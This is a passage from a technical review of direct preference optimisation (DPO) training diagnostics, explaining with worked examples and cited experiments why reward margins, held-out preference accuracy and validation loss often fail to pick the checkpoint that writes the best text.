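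However, chosen reward is less closely linked to quality than these scores suggest. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO-Shift and DPO scored almost the same on POPE (86.87 and 86.85), both below the untuned model's 88.80. DPO also raised the larger model's score on an instruction-following test from 0.480 to 0.500, though ACPO reached 0.570.

### Why solved pairs stop contributing

Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's change in log-probability minus the rejected one's, so that the margin is $m = \beta\Delta$. The loss on the pair is $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$, and differentiating it gives

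$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta \, \frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The size of this derivative, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, determines how strongly an update pushes the two responses apart. It is close to $\beta$ for a pair the model gets badly wrong and close to zero for a pair it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

| Margin $m$ | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
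|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.047 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.50 because every margin starts at zero. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that this holds regardless of how large a quality gap the raters saw, so a near tie starts with the same weight as an obvious win. The margins then grow at different speeds, and the weights of the easy pairs soon fall close to zero.

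The mean margin can hide a split between solved and unsolved pairs. If 90 of 100 pairs have reached a margin of 6 and the other ten are stuck at −2, the mean is 5.2, which looks excellent. Yet the ten unsolved pairs supply about 98% of the total weight.

Comparing the mean margin with the mean loss can reveal such a split. If all 100 pairs had a margin of 5.2, the mean loss would be 0.0055, but in the split dataset it is 0.215. Because $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ is convex, the mean loss is never lower than the loss at the mean margin, and a wide gap between the two means that margins vary widely between pairs. Any plain DPO log is enough for this comparison, although a histogram of margins is clearer.

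Sasaki and Sato found that GPT-2 models took hundreds of epochs to concentrate their weight on a few pairs, but larger models did so within three epochs. When Sasaki and Sato tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the top tenth of pairs held 11–12% of the total weight after one epoch and 40–42% after two. After three epochs, the share was 52% for Llama and 44% for Mistral.

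The pairs that keep their weight may be subtle comparisons worth learning, or they may have the wrong label. Some methods nevertheless use the margin to judge the data. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, describes β-DPO, which raises $\beta$ for batches with a large average margin and tends to filter out pairs whose margins are unusually high or low. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes the idea that the margin indicates a pair's quality. Its examples include a high-margin pair whose label looked close to reversed, and a low-margin pair whose rejected response was clearly much worse. These few examples don't show how common such pairs are. Rho avoids the problem by training a separate reward model to estimate how strong each preference is.

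A solved pair's margin can keep rising even when its gradient weight is negligible, because updates on unsolved pairs change parameters that all pairs share. Late growth in the mean margin is therefore weak evidence that the model is still learning about preferences.

### Beta and response length change the scale

Beta multiplies the gradient as well as the logged margin, so it also affects how large $\Delta$ becomes in the first place.

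Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives a rough rule for the combined effect. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops once $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ drops below a small tolerance $\tau$, which stands for noise, a decaying learning rate and the limited length of the run. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

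If $\beta$ is $2\tau$ or less, the gradient is below the tolerance from the start and the model hardly moves. With $\tau = 0.0006$, close to the value that Kruzhilov estimated from one set of runs, the rule predicts these end points:

| $\beta$ | Final $\Delta$ | Logged margin $\beta\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 5.1 |

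Between $\beta = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the logged margin grows sixfold while the underlying change shrinks by a factor of about eight. Ranking these runs by margin would therefore reverse their order by how much the model changed.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset with plain stochastic gradient descent, and the runs roughly followed the predicted shape. The model barely moved at the smallest $\beta$, and it ended further from its reference at $\beta = 0.002$ than at $\beta = 0.01$. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly mask the effect, though training also stalled under AdamW when $\beta$ was very small. Like the logged margin, the loss depends on $\beta$ and $\Delta$ only through their product. Some runs had nearly identical loss curves but differed several-fold in KL divergence from the reference model. Dividing the logged margin by $\beta$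 recovers $\Delta$ and makes runs on the same data easier to compare.

Comparisons between datasets must also correct for length, because an implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.05 on average and lowers that of each rejected token by the same amount. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair of 50-token responses has a margin of 0.5 and a pair of 500-token responses has a margin of 5. The change per token is the same, but $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.38 for the short pair and 0.007 for the long one. In a dataset of mixed lengths, the long pairs tend to saturate first.

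For this reason, Huang and colleagues set ACPO's target margin in proportion to the combined length of the two responses. They left SimPO out of their plot of margins. SimPO averages log-probabilities over the response's length and uses no reference model, so its rewards are on a different scale.

### Why the best margin can be infinite

DPO has no finite margin at which it stops pushing a pair apart. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced the problem to the way DPO handles unanimous preferences. Suppose that many annotators compare the same two responses and a share $p$ of them prefer the first. The expected loss at margin $m$ is

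$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

and it is lowest at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 80% prefer the first response, the best margin is about 1.4, and if 99% do, it is about 4.6. If everyone does, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the optimal model gives the rejected response a probability of zero. Changing $\beta$ does not help, because it only sets how much $\Delta$ a given margin requires, and an infinite margin requires an infinite $\Delta$ at any $\beta$.

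True unanimity may be rare, but small samples often make preferences look unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 0.8 that appears as 1 because only a few people judged the pair. At that preference, three independent judgements would all favour the more popular response 51% of the time, and if each pair is judged only once, every pair looks unanimous.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the separate reward model, so it underfits and its scores stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

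Their alternative, IPO, gives every pair the same finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The IPO loss is zero when $\beta\Delta = 1/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response's change in log-probability should exceed the rejected one's by 5, and if the difference grows beyond that, the gradient reverses and shrinks it. In a successful IPO run, the mean margin should therefore level off near 0.5. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, IPO's rewards hardly moved while DPO's margin climbed to 27. Rho objects that using the same target for every pair can be too conservative, because it limits how much the model learns from pairs that are still informative.

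Limiting the margin doesn't limit the probability of responses outside the preference data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case with three possible responses, only two of which appear in the preference data. IPO's loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but not their total, so any amount of probability can go to the third. If the reference model gives the third response zero probability, the KL divergence from the reference is unbounded even though the IPO loss is at its minimum.

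### Testing the gap against output quality

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether models produce better outputs when they assign higher likelihood to chosen responses, or when the gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses is larger. They tuned two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a larger in-house dataset. They compared three losses (DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC) and tried six values of each loss's main hyperparameter, such as $\beta$ for DPO. They trained for at most one epoch.

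The models answered 433 prompts that included coding, reasoning and closed questions. A closed-source reward model measured quality by scoring each answer and a competitor's answer to the same prompt. The main competitor was GPT-3.5-Turbo. The logistic function turned the difference in scores into a win probability.

The best checkpoints usually had middling likelihoods, rather than the highest likelihood for chosen responses and the lowest for rejected ones. A quadratic curve fit the relation between chosen likelihood and win probability with about 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model, and about 26% less for the 35B model. The runs with the largest gaps between chosen and rejected likelihoods were not the best either. Under DPO and IPO, very large gaps coincided with a win probability that fell after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through an epoch of UltraFeedback at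 a batch size of 32.

Factual recall followed a different pattern. On two sets of trivia-style questions, models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood answered more accurately. A team that cares mainly about recall might therefore prefer a different checkpoint from a team that cares about open-ended writing.

Shi and colleagues measured the gap using log-probabilities averaged per token on held-out pairs, without subtracting the reference model's values. Unlike the implicit reward margin, this gap need not start at zero and does not scale with $\beta$. The runs also differed in $\beta$ or its equivalent, which affects much more than the gap, so a large gap may have accompanied the decline without causing it. Instead, Shi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the entropy and total probability of the model's most likely next tokens.

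*Preference learning made easy* (2025) uses a small calculation to show that a model with lower loss can be worse, even without large models or imperfect judges. One model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, and another gives them 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first model has the lower DPO loss (0.59 against 0.64), but it also has a slightly lower win rate against the starting model (0.69 against 0.70) and a larger KL divergence from it. In full-sized runs, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also found higher evaluation losses alongside better win rates.

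In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) concluded that the sign of the chosen reward was a better guide to picking a checkpoint than the margin or reward accuracy. Tang compared 16 DPO configurations of Qwen3.5-9B on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Each of the 161 preference pairs in the final dataset contrasted an action from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task. Configurations whose chosen reward stayed positive improved the agent's results. Those with a negative chosen reward had higher margins but showed catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of abilities the model had before training.

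That rule comes from one model and one benchmark, and Tang found it in the same 16 configurations that support it. It also has exceptions. Huang and colleagues' DPO run ended with a chosen reward of about +2, yet the 14B model's POPE score dropped. Rafailov and colleagues' argument implies that the average chosen reward will be negative whenever the reference model already writes responses like the chosen ones, whether or not the outputs get worse.

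### Patterns that still inform

A margin that stays near zero usually points to a fault in the setup. The learning rate or $\beta$ may be too small, as in Kruzhilov's runs, or the chosen and rejected texts may be almost identical. Contradictory labels can also keep the margin low. If annotators prefer one response only 60% of the time, the best margin for that comparison is about 0.4, so a low plateau may be correct. A flat margin also doesn't prove that the model hasn't changed, because both log-probabilities may have fallen by the same amount.

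When the margin jumps, it helps to find out which pairs caused it. A few very long responses can be enough to raise the average of a small batch. A jump at the start of a new epoch, when the model sees its training pairs again, suggests memorisation, especially if the margin on held-out pairs does not move. DPO can do little to reverse a jump, because a pair that lands at a margin of 10 keeps only about one ten-thousandth of its starting gradient weight, and that remaining weight still pushes the margin up. A jump is a reason to investigate, but none of the experiments above measured how often one comes before worse outputs.

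Plotting the chosen and rejected rewards separately shows when the margin is growing only because the rejected reward is falling. This pattern is common, and some runs that show it end well, so it does not justify stopping a run. Knowing when it begins may be more useful, because an engineer can save a checkpoint at that point and compare its answers with those from later in the run. In Huang and colleagues' DPO run, the chosen reward rose at first and then declined markedly after about step 1,000, so any further growth in the margin had to come from the rejected responses.

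## Held-out preference accuracy and validation loss across epochs

To guard against overfitting, people usually hold some data out of training, score the model on it at intervals and stop when the score gets worse. In preference tuning, the held-out data are preference pairs and the scores are loss and accuracy. These scores can show that a model has begun to memorise its training pairs. They are much less reliable for finding the checkpoint that produces the best text, and in several experiments since 2024, choosing by these scores would have selected the wrong checkpoint.

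### Two accuracies that can disagree

Reward accuracy compares changes in log-probability and ranking accuracy compares current values, so a pair can be correct under either metric and incorrect under the other. The table shows two invented pairs with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability, reference → trained | −140 → −138 | −100 → −110 |
| Rejected log-probability, reference → trained | −120 → −128 | −130 → −135 |
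| Implicit reward margin | 1 | −0.5 |
| Loss | 0.313 | 0.974 |
| Reward accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0 | 1 |

In pair A, training raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected response's by 10 nats (units of natural log-probability), but the rejected response had started 20 nats ahead under the reference model. In pair B, training lowered the chosen response's relative log-probability by 5 nats, but the chosen response had started 30 nats ahead. Both metrics average 50% over the two pairs but disagree on each one.

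A pair's loss is below its starting value of 0.693 exactly when its margin is positive, so reward accuracy is the share of pairs whose loss is below that value. Accuracy therefore largely repeats the information in the loss. The main difference is that one pair with a very large loss can dominate the mean loss but counts only once in the accuracy.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, because users receive samples from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference model. They measured it for several openly available chat models and mostly found values below 60%. On the validation pairs of Alpaca Farm, a dataset in which several people judged each pair, DPO training raised ranking accuracy from 41.5% in the fine-tuned starting model to 42.1% for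 Zephyr-7B, and from 41.9% to 42.1% for Tulu-2-7B.

These figures are below 50% partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability. When Chen and colleagues averaged the log-probability over tokens instead, Zephyr-7B scored 54.3%. They caution that the averaged score may mean little in practice because it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood.

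### How low the loss must go to correct a ranking

Chen and colleagues also worked out how much a pair's loss must fall before the model ranks the pair correctly. Let $c$ be the reference model's preference for the rejected response, in nats:

$$c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The implicit reward margin is then

$$m = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + c\right]$$

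The trained model ranks the pair correctly when the first log-probability is at least as high as the second, which means that $m \ge \beta c$. Since the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$ and falls as $m$ grows, the ranking is correct if and only if

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

For $c = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is $-\log \sigma(2) = \log(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.127. The loss starts at 0.693, so it must fall by more than four fifths before the ranking changes. Reward accuracy on the same pair switches from 0 to 1 as soon as the loss drops below 0.693.

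The next table gives the threshold for other values of $c$, again with $\beta = 0.1$. The pair's gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5, and the last column shows its value when the ranking changes.

| $c$ (nats) | Loss needed | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

With a gap of 50 nats, the pair loses almost all its influence on the updates well before the model ranks it correctly. Real gaps can be far larger. In one HH-RLHF pair, the chosen response is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service and the rejected response is "You're welcome." After fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B gave the short reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher than the long one. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, DPO's loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over three runs, so training had widened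 the gap.

Changing the loss to IPO does not remove the problem. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target is a gain of 5 nats, so a pair that started out misranked by 20 nats would still be misranked by 15 nats at zero loss.

Some of these rankings should stay as they are, even in theory. If a share $p$ of people prefer the chosen response, Chen and colleagues show that the ideal solution of DPO's objective satisfies

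$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = -c + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the second term is 13.9, too small to overcome a gap of 20 nats. The ideal solution would correct that ranking only if more than 88% of people preferred the chosen response. Low ranking accuracy can therefore result from keeping the model near its reference, which the objective is designed to do.

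This explains only part of the shortfall. On Alpaca Farm, the ideal solution for Zephyr-7B would rank a median of 99% of pairs correctly across five values of $\beta$. That estimate is probably too high, because it uses only about four votes per pair and treats a unanimous vote as near certainty.

### Win rate can fall before validation loss rises

To see how rankings change during training, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. They trained the two smaller models for five epochs and Llama for one. They then sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the current model did.

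When validation loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that were wrong at the start. Until then, the loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had begun to rise. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have missed most of that improvement, though it is doubtful that the improvement was desirable.

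The doubt comes from a second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate during Pythia 2.8B's first epoch. They measured win rate by having GPT-4 compare 500 of the model's responses with the reference model's. Both metrics rose at first, but then win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and training and test loss kept falling. Early stopping on test loss would therefore have missed the checkpoints with higher win rates.

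The prompts for these 500 responses came from the training set, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the decline. Chen and colleagues suspect that once the model is far from its reference, increasing the margin further damages abilities it gained in pre-training. They also trained versions with a modified loss that multiplied the reference term by a factor between 0 and 2. When the factor was 1.25 or more, win rate and ranking accuracy moved in the same direction. The evidence comes from one model and one dataset, but it suggests that a gain in ranking accuracy is a better sign of a higher win rate early in a run than late.

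### Loss and accuracy across many runs

In a larger experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether held-out metrics can at least rank finished runs. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$ at each size, for a total of 63 configurations.

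Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on the summaries, then trained for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs, with a batch size of 128 and a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Rafailov and colleagues also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints from each run. For every evaluation, they sampled summaries of the same 256 held-out posts at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 512 tokens, and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the model's summary and the one in the dataset. They randomised the order of the two summaries because order can bias a judge's choice.

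For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size, since larger models both fit the preferences better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, a run with higher reward accuracy was no more likely to have a higher win rate. The training objective's loss did not predict win rate any better, whereas in pre-training a lower loss has generally meant a more capable model.

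Sampling error and differences in $\beta$ could hide a modest relationship. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the accuracies are similarly uncertain. The loss comparison also mixes runs with different values of $\beta$, which change the scale of the reward margin and therefore of the loss. This affects reward accuracy less, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. Still, a metric that cannot separate good runs from bad ones among 63 configurations is a poor basis for choosing between two.

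In most runs with a weak KL constraint, win rate peaked after a quarter of the epoch and then fell, while KL divergence from the reference model kept growing. At this batch size, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate had finished warming up only 30 updates earlier. The model had not seen any pair twice by then, so repeated training data cannot have caused the decline.

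*Preference learning made easy* gives a more general reason why accuracy and win rate differ. It argues that a sensible score should give a response more credit when people are more likely to prefer it, and should weight each response in proportion to how often the model produces it. Only win rate and close variants of it meet both requirements. Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second because it gives equal weight to responses that the model would almost never write. The argument assumes that the preference data are the only standard of quality, so it does not rule out tests of factual accuracy or safety. The paper recommends choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

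### Training for several epochs

Many preference datasets are small, so teams often train on them for more than one epoch. The usual signs of overfitting then appear in the logs. Training loss drops at the start of each new epoch because the model has already been trained on those pairs. Training accuracy approaches 100% while held-out accuracy levels off, and held-out loss reaches a minimum and then rises. In Chen and colleagues' five-epoch runs, most seeds reached that minimum at the end of the first epoch.

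These signs did not always coincide with worse chat performance. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained the chat model Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on about 200,000 synthetic dialogues and then running DPO on UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.1$. After one epoch of DPO, the model classified its training pairs perfectly, which they took as strong overfitting. Yet the best version had one epoch of fine-tuning and three of DPO. It scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades, and 90.6% on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

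They also found that longer DPO training made the model worse if the supervised stage had run for more than one epoch. A recommendation to train with DPO for three epochs therefore depends on the starting checkpoint.

Work since 2025 has found clearer damage. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained four models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters for five epochs on about 73,000 pairs. Two judge models compared each model's outputs with its outputs before preference tuning, so a length-corrected win rate of 50% means no net improvement.

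With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO took the 360-million-parameter model to a win rate of 71.8% after one epoch, but the rate fell to 53.2% by the fifth. The 1-billion-parameter model fell from 44.7% to 11.8%, so by the end the judges preferred the untuned model's answers almost nine times out of ten. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 64.5%, but Najafi and Fyshe trained it in a more restricted way, updating only small matrices added to its attention layers.

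Held-out reward accuracy was a poor guide to choosing $\beta$ in this experiment. It favoured $\beta = 0.01$ for every model, including the 1-billion-parameter one, which reached 51.4% late in training with $\beta = 0.05$. Najafi and Fyshe had used the same metric to tune other hyperparameters, so selecting for accuracy may have contributed to the collapse, which the metric also failed to predict. Their paper proposes a rival to DPO, but this problem with model selection exists whether or not the rival is better.

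In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, DPO's win rate against the initial model also rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss did not select the best checkpoint.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO and a weighted variant called WPO both scored worse when trained on the full dataset than on 100,000 samples, according to a "gold" reward model that stood in for human preferences. Overfitting to the training prompts may explain this, but the paper does not test that explanation.

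Damage can also be concentrated in one kind of task. Among Tang's 16 DPO configurations of a customer-service agent, one overfitted and its score on banking tasks collapsed to 0.01, while another improved on airline, retail and banking tasks. An average over a mixed validation set could easily hide such a failure.

### How an overfitted run can still score well

Tunstall and colleagues' result is compatible with the later ones because a model can overfit to preference pairs without writing worse answers. Suppose that a held-out set has 100 pairs. At an early checkpoint, 75 of them have a margin of 2 and 25 have a margin of −1. Later, every margin is four times as large.

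| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on 75 correctly classified pairs | 2 | 8 |
| Margin on 25 misclassified pairs | −1 | −4 |
| Reward accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Mean validation loss | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Validation loss more than doubles, although every pair is classified as before. The correctly classified pairs had little loss left to remove, while the loss on each misclassified pair grew much larger. A rising validation loss may therefore reflect excessive confidence on a minority of pairs, some of which may be mislabelled. Perfect training accuracy is also weak evidence of harm, because it requires only a positive margin on every pair, however small.

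By contrast, the single-epoch runs by Chen and colleagues and by Rafailov and colleagues show over-optimisation without the usual signs of overfitting. In over-optimisation, answers get worse while the training objective keeps improving.

Zephyr-7B did well even though it had far more updates than Rafailov and colleagues' runs. Three epochs on UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts at a batch size of 32 come to about 6,000 updates, while their runs had about 720, with larger batches and the same peak learning rate. The number of updates therefore does not explain Zephyr's results, and model quality and data are more plausible explanations. Mistral 7B was a stronger starting point than any Pythia model, and UltraFeedback covers many kinds of request, whereas the Reddit data contain only summaries. Size seems to matter as well, since the 1-billion-parameter Pythia models deteriorated almost at once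 and the 6.9-billion-parameter models deteriorated less readily.

The benchmarks may also have inflated Zephyr-7B's scores. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback and then judged Zephyr-7B on both chat benchmarks, so a model that had learned GPT-4's preferences would score well even if other readers saw no improvement. The AlpacaEval score also had no correction for length, unlike the win rates that Najafi and Fyshe reported. Tunstall and colleagues noted that the model was much weaker at mathematics and coding than the leading proprietary models. None of these experiments varied the starting model, data and judge separately, so the relative importance of each is uncertain.

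A rise in validation loss after the first epoch is a reason to compare the outputs of neighbouring checkpoints, but neither a rise nor a fall shows whether the latest checkpoint is better or worse. Saving only one checkpoint per epoch may also miss the best model, which in Rafailov and colleagues' runs often came a quarter of the way through the first epoch.

### What a held-out set is good for

Held-out pairs remain useful for finding faults in the data and code. The first check comes before training, when the loss on every pair should be 0.693 if the model and its reference are identical. A clearly different value suggests that the run loaded the wrong reference checkpoint, formats the text differently for the two models, or left dropout (the random disabling of parts of the network during training) on.

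Once training starts, held-out reward accuracy well below 50% with high training accuracy suggests that the chosen and rejected columns are swapped in one of the two sets. If they are swapped in both, the curves will look normal and the model will learn the reverse of the intended preferences. Reading twenty pairs is enough to catch this.

If held-out accuracy rises with training accuracy to nearly 100%, the most likely causes are forms of data leakage, such as duplicated prompts or an accidental clue to the label. For instance, every rejected response might come from a model that begins its answers with the same phrase. People disagree about many pairs, so accuracy this high on unseen prompts is implausible unless one response in each pair is obviously bad.

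Held-out pairs can also help to locate label errors. A model trained for several epochs may assign a large positive margin to a mislabelled training pair because it has memorised the label, which it cannot do for a pair it never saw. To score the whole dataset this way, an engineer can divide it into five parts, train a model on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. The engineer can then check the pairs with the most negative margins first.

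Pairs with very negative margins are worth inspecting before any are deleted. Chen and colleagues found that easily learned pairs usually had a chosen response that was clearly better, while hard pairs were substantially longer. A very negative margin may therefore come from a wrong label, a close decision or a long response. Comparing pairs of similar length helps separate the effect of length from the other two causes.

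A held-out set cannot reveal a fault that it shares with the training set. Tang first trained the agent on pairs whose prompts lacked the tool instructions it received in use, and its average reward fell from 0.349 before training to 0.296. Held-out pairs from the same source would have lacked the instructions too, so the agent could have classified them well even though its reward fell. Tang's second dataset kept the instructions in the prompts.

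### Splitting by prompt

A random split of pairs can leak information even when no pair appears twice. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, from which a team can form up to six pairs. Suppose response A beats response B in a training pair and response C in a held-out pair. Training that raises A's log-probability also increases the held-out margin, even if the model has learned nothing that applies to other prompts.

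To avoid this, the team should assign each prompt to either the training set or the held-out set before making any pairs. A simple way is to standardize the prompt's spacing and capitalization, then compute a hash, a fixed number derived from the text. Prompts whose hash falls in a chosen range go to the held-out set. Each prompt then stays in the same set when the team adds data or builds new pairs from it.

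Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations, so it helps to group near-duplicates first. In HH-RLHF, the prompt is often a dialogue history, and one example may contain the opening turns of another. Grouping by the first user message keeps such examples together, although common openings such as greetings can create very large groups.

Held-out prompts should stay out of both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. If the reference model has trained on the chosen responses to those prompts, it assigns them unusually high probabilities, which distorts ranking accuracy and every later comparison with the reference.

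A team that tries many settings will eventually find one that suits its validation set by luck. Chen and colleagues split the HH-RLHF test set in half, using one half for tuning and the other for evaluation. With 500 prompts and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, and halving it takes 2,000 prompts. If each prompt supplies several pairs, it is safer to base the margin of error on the number of prompts than on the number of pairs.

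## Why metrics on fixed pairs miss degenerate generations

Chosen log-probabilities, margins, held-out accuracy and validation loss each failed to identify the better checkpoint in some of the runs described so far. All four are computed on fixed pairs, so a model's generations can start to loop while these metrics look just as they would in a healthy run.

### What a DPO log depends on

For each preference pair, the loss, implicit rewards, margin and both accuracies depend on four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the trained model and under the reference model. The reference model's two numbers never change, so these metrics depend on the trained model only through its log-probabilities for the stored responses. The entropy that TRL logs is a partial exception because it depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, but only at positions along the stored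 text.

Those stored responses hold almost none of the model's total probability. A log-probability of −120, as in the first section's invented pair, is a probability of about $10^{-52}$, and a million such responses would total only $10^{-46}$. A sampled answer soon departs from any stored one. If each stored token has a probability of 0.30, only about one sample in 400 still matches the stored response after five tokens. Once a sample departs, every later token depends on a context that these metrics never cover. This matters especially for repetition, because the chance that a model repeats a phrase a fourth time depends on the three repeats already in the context, and ordinary stored responses don't contain such repeats.

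As explained in the first section, the loss does not depend on which responses gain the probability that the stored responses lose. Probability can also move between two unstored responses without changing the probabilities of the stored ones.

Two models can therefore have the same values on all these metrics and still generate different text. This argument doesn't show how often that happens in training, which is an empirical question.

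### Two models with the same log

Suppose a prompt has five possible outputs: the chosen response, the rejected response, a good paraphrase of the chosen response, a repetition loop, and all other text grouped together. The table gives invented probabilities of each output for the reference model and two models after training.

| Response | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
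| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Good paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Loop | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Everything else | 0.099 | 0.0397 | 0.0687 |

In both models, the chosen response's log-probability falls from −1.20 to −3.51 and the rejected one's falls from −1.20 to −8.11. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are −0.23 and −0.69, the margin is 0.46 and the loss is 0.489. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are both 1. All these values are the same for both models, but model A loops nine times in ten, while model B writes a good answer nine times in ten.

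Reverse KL separates them because it averages over the trained model's own samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For model A, the loop contributes $0.90 \times \log(0.90/0.001)$, or 6.1 nats, and the other terms bring the total down to about 5.9. Model B's total is about 0.9. (Both figures treat "everything else" as a single response.) In practice, estimating this sum requires samples from the trained model, so an engineer cannot estimate it from the stored pairs.

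The example gives the stored pair 60% of the reference model's probability to keep the numbers readable. Real pairs hold so little probability that losing it could never make a loop likely. In practice, a fall in the chosen log-probability (likelihood displacement) matters as a symptom, because similar answers outside the stored pairs may also be losing probability. Models A and B have the same symptom.

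### An objective with too many solutions

In the same work as their 63 summarisation runs, Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to the shape of the objective. They write the preference data as a matrix with one column for every possible response and one row for every comparison. Each row has +1 under the chosen response, −1 under the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. In the example above, the only row is

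$$q = (1, -1, 0, 0, 0)$$

Multiplying each entry in the row by the corresponding change in log-probability and adding the results gives the difference on which the loss depends. The entries for the paraphrase, the loop and everything else are zero, so changes in their log-probabilities do not affect this difference.

More preference data can never add enough constraints to cover all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, while a large preference dataset has perhaps a few hundred thousand comparisons. Each comparison constrains at most one direction of change, and the loss is flat along the directions that no comparison constrains.

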